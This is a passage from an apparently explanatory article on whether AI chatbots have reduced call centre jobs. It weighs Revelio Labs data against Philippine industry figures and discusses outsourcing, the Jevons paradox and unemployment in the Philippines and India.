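The decline began in high-income countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. The timing is only weak evidence that AI was the cause, because companies that moved work to poorer countries would also have cut jobs in rich ones first. Better evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call centre employment moved in line with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. A general slump in office jobs cannot explain this, though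 better self-service apps or a drop in online shopping after the pandemic might.

Call centre workers in poorer countries may not have the online career profiles that Revelio relies on, so the world total is less precise than a figure with a decimal implies.

Large operators expect further savings. The French company TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm, has predicted that AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Neither company has shown that it has achieved these savings, and costs could fall without an equal fall in jobs.

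### A growing industry in the Philippines

In August 2026, five weeks before Revelio's report, Rogelberg wrote in *Fortune* that overseas call centre employment was still rising. The article relied on Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who used figures from the Philippine industry association. Those figures show employment rising every year from 2016 through 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million.

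Slok explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In his account, as AI makes each customer contact cheaper, companies serve more customers through more channels and need more people. In the task framework, this happens when price elasticity is high. But the Philippine industry was already growing fast years before ChatGPT, so its growth does not show that AI contributed. Customers may also want only so much support, however cheap it becomes.

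The number of call centre workers worldwide can fall while it grows in one country. Suppose that at the peak there were 100 workers, 40 in rich countries and 60 elsewhere. If the rich countries lost a fifth of theirs and the others added 4.5%, the total would fall by 5.3%, to 94.7. Rogelberg puts average monthly pay at about $2,866 for American call centre workers and $243 to $1,948 for Filipino workers. This gap gives companies a strong reason to move the work.

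Geography doesn't fully explain the difference between the Revelio and Philippine figures, because Revelio finds that call centres in middle-income countries have also stalled or declined. The Philippine figures stop in 2025, while Revelio's continue into 2026, when the fall was steepest. The Philippine association also represents the whole outsourcing industry, including medical records, accounting and software as well as call centres, so its total can grow even if the number of people answering customers does not.

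Slok also notes that between 2021 and July 2026 unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India, and he argues that AI would have hurt these two countries first. National unemployment is a poor test of AI's effect on these jobs. The Philippines has a labour force of about 50 million, so if 5% of its 2 million outsourcing workers lost their jobs and found no others, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. 2021 is also an unusual starting year because the pandemic had raised unemployment.

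The effect would be even harder to see in India, where outsourcing employs a much smaller share of a far larger workforce. India's business-process industry employs about 1.65 million people in call centres, payroll and data handling. But Reuters reported in October 2025, citing the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, that the industry had added fewer than 17,000 jobs in each of the previous two years, compared with 130,000 in 2022–23. Because the industry was still growing, total employment would not show that young Indians looking for a first office job faced far fewer openings. Weaker demand from American clients after 2022 could explain part of the slowdown.

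People who leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely move into the office jobs that are still growing. Revelio Labs found that 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, software, data or client account management, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.
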